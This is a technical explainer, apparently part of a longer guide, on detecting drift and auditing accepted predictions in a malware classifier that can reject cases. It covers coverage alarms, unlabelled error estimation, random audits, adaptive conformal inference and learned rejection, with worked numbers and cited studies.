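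## How can an operator tell that the accepted set has gone bad?

Without labels, an operator can see that the scores have changed, but not whether the accepted predictions are still right. The operator can estimate the error rate from unlabelled cases only by making an assumption about the drift. To measure it, they need true labels for a random sample of accepted cases. In the running example, 100 such labels a month would use a quarter of the reviewers' budget.

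### What rejection counts and scores reveal

The operator should track the rejection rate rather than the rejection count, which is easier to watch but also changes with the number of arrivals. In the running example, the normal rate is 8%, with a monthly standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. A rate below 7% or above 9% is therefore fairly strong evidence that the scores have changed.

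A fall in the rejection rate deserves as much attention as a rise, because new cases that look ordinary can lower the rate while undetected errors in the accepted set increase.

If the operator re-fits the threshold every month, the number of rejections stays closer to the quota even when the scores change, so the threshold becomes a better sign of that change than the count. If the threshold has to rise from 0.30 to 0.45 to produce 400 rejections, the model has become less certain about the incoming cases.

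It also helps to track the two predicted classes separately. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) compared detectors' confidence on two Android datasets as the data drifted. They found that average confidence was consistently lower for malware than for harmless apps, and concluded that drift mainly affects malware. If only a tenth of the apps are malicious, even a large drop in confidence for malware barely changes the overall average.

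Operators can also test whether the inputs have changed, but these tests may flag harmless changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on individual features don't take the model's performance into account. Measuring the size of the change doesn't solve this. Over a year, Alam and colleagues measured how far each month's apps had moved from the training data. The distances grew more on the dataset with the larger feature set, but F1 followed them more closely on the other dataset. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi (2021) also found that common distance measures did not reliably predict a classifier's accuracy on new data.

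### The coverage alarm

Bar-Shalom and colleagues use their coverage guarantee, described earlier, to detect changes in the scores. The alarm works as follows:

1. On old, unlabelled cases, compute ten thresholds with guaranteed coverages $b_1, \dots, b_{10}$, spread from 10% to just below 100%.
2. Collect a window of new cases and find the share $\hat{c}_j$ that each threshold accepts.
3. Average the shortfalls, counting a threshold as zero if its coverage is above the guaranteed level:

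$$V = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \max(0,\; b_j - \hat{c}_j).$$

4. Raise an alarm if a t-test finds that $V$ is significantly above zero.

Using ten thresholds helps because drift can occur entirely within the accepted set. In one window of 1,000 unfamiliar photographs, coverage was still above its bound at the 90% level but far below its bound at around the 40% level. An operator who watched only the rejection rate at 90% coverage would have missed the change.

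Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the alarm on three image classifiers with noisy, rotated, shrunken, deliberately manipulated and unusual photographs. With windows of 50 images, the AUROC (the probability that a drifted window gets a higher alarm score than an undrifted one) was above 90% for all three. The strongest competing method did not reach 90% on one classifier even with windows of 100 images. The alarm is also fast, because it stores only ten thresholds and their bounds. A check took less than a millisecond, compared with 95 seconds for the competing method when it had a million old cases to compare.

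These results do not show how the alarm handles gradual ageing, because all the drift came from altering or replacing images. An operator also can't work out from the AUROC how many false alarms to expect. The t-test treats the ten results for each case as separate observations, which probably makes it raise alarms too often. An operator should therefore run the test on past months without drift and use the results to set the alarm level.

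The alarm goes off only when coverage falls, so it cannot detect harmful new cases that look ordinary and raise coverage. It also cannot detect a change in the labels that does not affect the scores, and neither can any other method that uses only scores.

### Estimating the error rate from unlabelled cases

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating the error rate from scores. The operator uses old labelled cases to choose a cut-off so that the share of cases with more doubtful scores equals the known error rate. In later months, the estimated error rate is the share of unlabelled cases with scores more doubtful than the cut-off.

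Garg and colleagues estimate the error over all cases, but an operator can apply the same rule to the accepted set. In the running example, 70 of the 4,600 accepted predictions are wrong, so the cut-off separates the 70 most doubtful accepted cases from the rest. These don't have to be the 70 mistakes, because the method assumes only that the number of cases on the doubtful side of the cut-off stays equal to the number of mistakes as the data change.

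The table applies this rule and the coverage alarm to the earlier drift examples, assuming that scores stay evenly spread within each band:

| Month | Rejection rate | Coverage alarm | Estimated accepted-set error | True accepted-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 8% | No | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| More doubtful cases | 20% | Yes | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| More confident mistakes | 8% | No | 1.5% | 5.0% |
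| New cases that look ordinary | 4% | No | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The estimated error rises, as it should, when cases become more doubtful. But when the new cases look ordinary, the estimate falls by half even though the true error almost triples.

Garg and colleagues report that their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, including one by Guillory and colleagues that compares the model's average confidence on old and new data. They tested image and text classifiers under both natural and artificial shifts. These results may not carry over to malware, because most scores in the test by Herzog and colleagues became worse at ranking mistakes above correct predictions. When that happens, the number of doubtful cases is a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

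Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of drift. The same unlabelled data can fit several error rates. For example, suppose a malware detector rejects every app that asks to send text messages and accepts the rest as benign. In the old data, 10% of apps are malware, and 80% of the malware and 10% of the harmless apps ask for this permission. The detector therefore rejects 17% of all apps, and 2.4% of the apps it accepts are malware.

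In a later month, 31% of apps ask for the permission. One possible reason is that the permission has become more popular among all developers, while the risk of malware is unchanged for apps with or without it. The accepted-set error is then still 2.4%. The other possible reason is that malware has grown to 30% of arrivals, while malware and benign apps each ask for the permission as often as before. The error is then 8.7%. The detector's inputs and scores are identical in both cases, so the operator needs outside knowledge or labels to tell them apart.

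### Testing for harmful changes only

Some methods try only to tell harmful drift from harmless drift, without estimating the error rate. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, D3M, which measures disagreement between plausible models.

One method gives a neural network a last layer that represents a range of possible outputs. It draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range, measures how often each set disagrees with the network's ordinary predictions, and records the highest disagreement rate. The method first repeats this on old data to establish which rates are normal. After deployment, it raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch is higher than, for example, 90% of those normal rates.

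The method assumes that disagreement rises when accuracy falls and stays normal otherwise. If all the alternatives confidently classify a new malware family as benign, they agree, so the method raises no alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other methods on data where accuracy was known to have dropped. They allowed false alarms in at most 10% of undrifted batches. The table gives the share of drifted batches that each method detected. Like D3M, Detectron looks for disagreement, but it has to keep the training data and retrain models during deployment. Black-box shift detection only tests whether the model's outputs have changed.

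| Data and batch size | D3M | Detectron | Black-box shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records, 10 cases | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| Heart disease records, 50 cases | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Newly collected photographs, 10 cases | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| Newly collected photographs, 50 cases | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals, 10 cases | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals, 50 cases | 99% | 96% | 87% |

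D3M's results varied widely between training runs. On 50 heart disease cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so one trained copy of the monitor may work well and another badly.

The study's only test of change over time used hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods. The model's performance hardly declined, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. This is good evidence that D3M can ignore harmless change, but there was no real decline for it to detect. When the researchers created harmful drift by changing the patients' ages, D3M and its competitors all detected it.

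Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, gradually added noise to images until a classifier's error exceeded a set limit. Two monitors that used a few labels raised an alarm during the test, but a monitor that used none never did.

**The model's own predictions can't replace labels.** DroidEvolver retrains itself on its own predictions. Alam and colleagues report that when later researchers tested it on data with a realistic share of malware, it reinforced its mistakes until its performance collapsed. ADAPT, the system Alam and colleagues built, reduces this risk by selecting the predictions it trains on more carefully, for example with a separate confidence limit for each class. It outperformed comparable methods on five malware datasets. Training this way can slow a detector's loss of accuracy,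 but it can't tell an operator how many accepted predictions are wrong, because the system would count a confident mistake as a correct label.

### Auditing a random sample of accepted cases

The operator can't judge the accepted set directly from reviewers' labels for rejected cases, because the share of mistakes among rejected cases can stay the same while errors among accepted cases increase. The operator needs labels for a random sample of accepted cases, drawn without regard to their scores.

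If reviewers audit 100 accepted cases a month, they should expect to find 1.5 mistakes at an error rate of 1.5%, and 5 at a rate of 5%. If they find one, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4.7% at 95% confidence, using the same binomial bound as for error targets, so one good month is weak evidence that the error rate is low.

Audits are more useful for detecting a large increase in the error rate. If the operator sets the alarm at four or more mistakes, it goes off in 74% of months when the error rate is 5%, and in 6% of months when the rate is the normal 1.5%. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 55%.

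The audit also takes reviewers away from 100 rejected cases. Those cases contain about 30 mistakes, while the audit finds one or two. In return, the operator has a good chance of noticing when silent errors rise from 70 to 230 a month.

Pooling six months of audits gives 600 cases. At an error rate of 1.5%, about 9 of them would be mistakes, and finding 9 would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 2.6%. If the rate stayed at 1.5%, an alarm set at 15 mistakes would go off about 4% of the time. If the rate rose to 3% and stayed there, the alarm would go off about 80% of the time once the pool contained only cases from after the rise. The alarm based on 100 cases would detect the same rise in only 35% of months.

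However, old cases in the pool delay the alarm. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the pool contains only 100 cases from after the jump a month later, and the chance of an alarm is about 27%. It rises to 63% in the second month and 87% in the third. By then, the system has made about 480 more silent errors than it would have made at the old rate. An operator can run one alarm on the latest month to detect sudden jumps and another on the pool to detect slow increases, but running both produces more false alarms.

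An ordinary confidence bound holds for one planned check, so an operator who checks after every label will eventually see a false alarm. Anytime-valid bounds avoid this because they hold at every check at once, with a stated probability. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives such an upper bound on accepted-set error from randomly chosen labels within a window. These bounds need wider margins than a bound for a single check.

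**Combining audits with cheaper labels.** Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of expert labels by adding a second model. It labels many cases cheaply, and the experts' labels correct its bias:

$$\text{estimated error} = \text{disagreement on unlabelled cases} + \text{true error in the audit} - \text{disagreement in the audit}.$$

Suppose a second detector disagrees with the first on 3% of accepted cases. In the audit, it disagrees on 4 of 100 cases, and experts find 2 mistakes. The estimated error rate is 3% + 2% − 4% = 1%. This estimate is correct on average even if the second detector is poor, but a good one reduces the random variation. The full method can give the second detector less weight if it has been unhelpful in the past.

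In the test with noisy images, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed its limit at step 600. The monitor that used a second model raised an alarm at around step 760, and the one that used only labels raised one at around step 800. When Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that answered questions, the average error passed its limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The second model therefore brought the alarm forward by 30 to 40 labels, but the monitor that used it still needed 160 to 220 labels after the error passed its limit, which would take about two months at 100 audits a month. These tests allowed false alarms in up to 25% of runs.

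The delay can grow with the age of the system, because the method monitors the average error since deployment. If the error has been 1.5% for two years and then jumps to 5%, the average takes about ten months to reach 2.5%. An operator who uses this method for years should restart the average from time to time.

Alam and colleagues note that sandboxes have long queues and that human analysts are even scarcer, so audit results may arrive well after the case. Auditors who instead rely on early verdicts from antivirus scanners may confirm the mistakes they are trying to find.

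### Moving the threshold as labels arrive

An operator who has labels for accepted cases can also use them to correct the threshold. The simplest way is to recalibrate after each shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models, is designed for labelled batches that may arrive after a shift. But a new guarantee requires many labels. In the running example, certifying an error limit of 1.5% for a threshold with a true error of 1% took about 1,700 labelled accepted cases, or 17 months of audits.

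Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a little after every label instead. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for systems that output a set of possible answers. Let $\alpha$ be the share of sets that may miss the true answer, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set at step $t$ missed it and 0 otherwise. The system builds each set for a working error level $\alpha_t$, which it updates by

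$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next sets larger, while a hit raises it slightly. The step size $\gamma$ determines how quickly $\alpha_t$ adjusts. If $\alpha$ is 1.4%, it takes about 70 hits to offset one miss.

A malware detector can use this method for rejection by accepting a case when the set contains one class and rejecting it when the set contains both. A set with both classes always includes the right one, so every miss is a mistake on an accepted case, unless the set is empty. A target of 1.4% of all cases corresponds to the 70 silent errors in the running example.

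Let $m_T$ be the number of misses in the first $T$ steps. Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the drift,

$$\left|\frac{m_T}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).$$

The adaptive method was tested on stock price volatility with $\alpha$ = 10% and $\gamma$ = 0.005. Its two-year averages stayed within the range expected by chance on four stocks where a fixed error level had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

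In that test, the true answer arrived every day at no cost. The detector would need a label for each of the 4,600 apps accepted a month, more than eleven times the budget. With a target of 1.4% and the same step size, the bound falls to one percentage point after about 19,800 cases. That takes four months if the operator updates on every case, but more than 16 years with a random 100 cases a month. Steps ten times as large would shorten the 16 years to less than two, but the threshold would fluctuate more.

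The guarantee covers a long-run average, so it leaves several things open:

- **Individual months can be bad.** In this example, the bound allows 198 more misses than planned at any time, nearly three times the normal monthly number.
- **The accepted-set error can stay high.** Suppose 5% of predictions are wrong throughout the high-confidence band. The method can get the misses down to 1.4% of all cases by accepting only 28% of them. The accepted-set error is still 5%, and reviewers receive 3,600 cases a month.
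- **The threshold never settles, even if the data are stable.** It moves after every label when the step size is constant.

Gui, Barber and Ma study how much of this instability is unavoidable in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026). Even with a perfect threshold, the total number of misses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)T}$. A method that keeps the total closer to its target than this must repeatedly move away from the right threshold. If the permitted deviation of the average shrinks in proportion to $T^{-\beta}$, the best possible method's total departure from the right threshold on stable data grows like $T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}$, so a long-run guarantee doesn't increase the growth rate unless $\beta$ exceeds 1/2. With a constant step size, $\beta$ is 1 and the departures grow in proportion to time. Gui and colleagues instead calibrate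 on all past labels and override the result only when the total is about to leave its permitted range.

Later methods improve other parts of the procedure. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a bound for shorter periods without requiring the size of the drift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reacts faster and keeps the long-run guarantee. Both still require the true answer after each prediction. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) is designed to control the accepted-set error itself and needs only feedback on whether an answer was right, such as a user's thumbs up or down. That saves work for a chatbot but not for a two-class malware detector, where knowing whether the prediction was right reveals the label.

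### Choosing which cases to label

Active risk control reduces the number of labels needed by requesting them where they are most informative. In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024), the system requests a label for case $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and counts each mistake it finds $1/q(x)$ times. A mistake in a case that had a 2% chance of being labelled therefore counts as 50. Every case must have some minimum chance of being labelled, including those with the highest confidence, because mistakes among excluded cases would never be counted.

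For each possible threshold, the system keeps a running product:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + \lambda_i\left(\theta - \frac{L_i}{q(x_i)}R_i\right)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the error limit, $L_i$ is 1 if case $i$ was labelled, $R_i$ is 1 if the threshold would have let through a mistake, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly each case counts. The product grows when mistakes are rarer than the limit allows. If the true error is at or above the limit, the product cannot grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the product after every label and loosen the threshold one step at a time, moving only to values whose product has reached 20.

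Xu and colleagues tested this with an error limit of 10% and labels for 30% of cases. In both a simulation and a test on ImageNet photographs, labelling that favoured the more uncertain cases brought the system closer to the best threshold than labelling the same number of cases at random. The failure rate stayed below the permitted 5%.

At 30%, the running example would need 1,500 labels a month, almost four times the budget of 400. Within that budget, collecting the 3,000 labels used in each ImageNet trial would take seven and a half months, and the guarantee assumes that the data do not drift during that time. The guarantee also requires an error measure that never rises as the threshold tightens, so it can limit accepted mistakes as a share of all cases, but not the accepted-set error directly. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a growing set of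 labelled cases.

Choosing audit cases in this way would help little in the running example. The best allocation of 100 audits, about 75 in the high-confidence band and 25 in the middle band, lowers the standard error of the estimated error rate of the accepted set only from 1.22 to 1.15 percentage points, because more than half of the silent errors are spread among 4,000 cases that all look safe.

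### Learning to classify and reject together

*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trains a malware detector that has no separate rejection threshold. The detector uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to learn whether to label each app "benign", label it "malware" or reject it.

The detector earns a reward for a correct answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one. Both amounts are ten times larger for malware, because only about a tenth of the apps are malicious, and they are also larger for more recent apps. When the detector rejects an app, it loses ten times the reward it would have earned if its answer would have been right, and gains a tenth of the penalty it avoided if its answer would have been wrong. Each rejection may also carry a fixed penalty.

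Taken literally, these rewards always make switching to the other class a better choice than rejecting. If the intended answer is wrong, switching earns the full reward and rejecting earns only a tenth of it. If the intended answer is right, switching carries a smaller penalty than rejecting. The trained detectors rejected apps anyway, presumably because trial and error did not find the best strategy.

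This makes the workload hard to control. On Android apps from 2022 and 2023, with a fixed cost of 0.1 and no retraining, the detector rejected an average of 53 apps a month with Drebin's features. With a smaller set of 379 features, it rejected 630 a month at the same cost.

McFadden and colleagues also retrained the detector on the apps it rejected. With Drebin's features, it then rejected only 8 apps a month, too few to learn from, and its F1 averaged 62.5%. Adding its most uncertain apps, for a total of 400 labels a month, raised F1 to 79.0% with 31 rejections. A version without the reject action, also trained on 400 labels a month, reached 77.4% with no rejections and 79.8% when they withheld its 50 most uncertain apps each month. Learned rejection was therefore about as effective as ranking apps by uncertainty in this setting.

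DRMD's F1 averaged 12 percentage points above that of the best competing detector across all settings with learned rejection and a fixed labelling budget. The difference varied widely, and DRMD was 7 points behind on the Transcendent data with Drebin's features, 400 labels a month and the same cost. Each result comes from a single training run.

The entire budget of 400 labels goes to apps that the detector rejected or found uncertain, and none goes to a random sample of accepted apps. An operator would need a separate audit to discover the confident mistakes that Herzog and colleagues found in DRMD's predictions.
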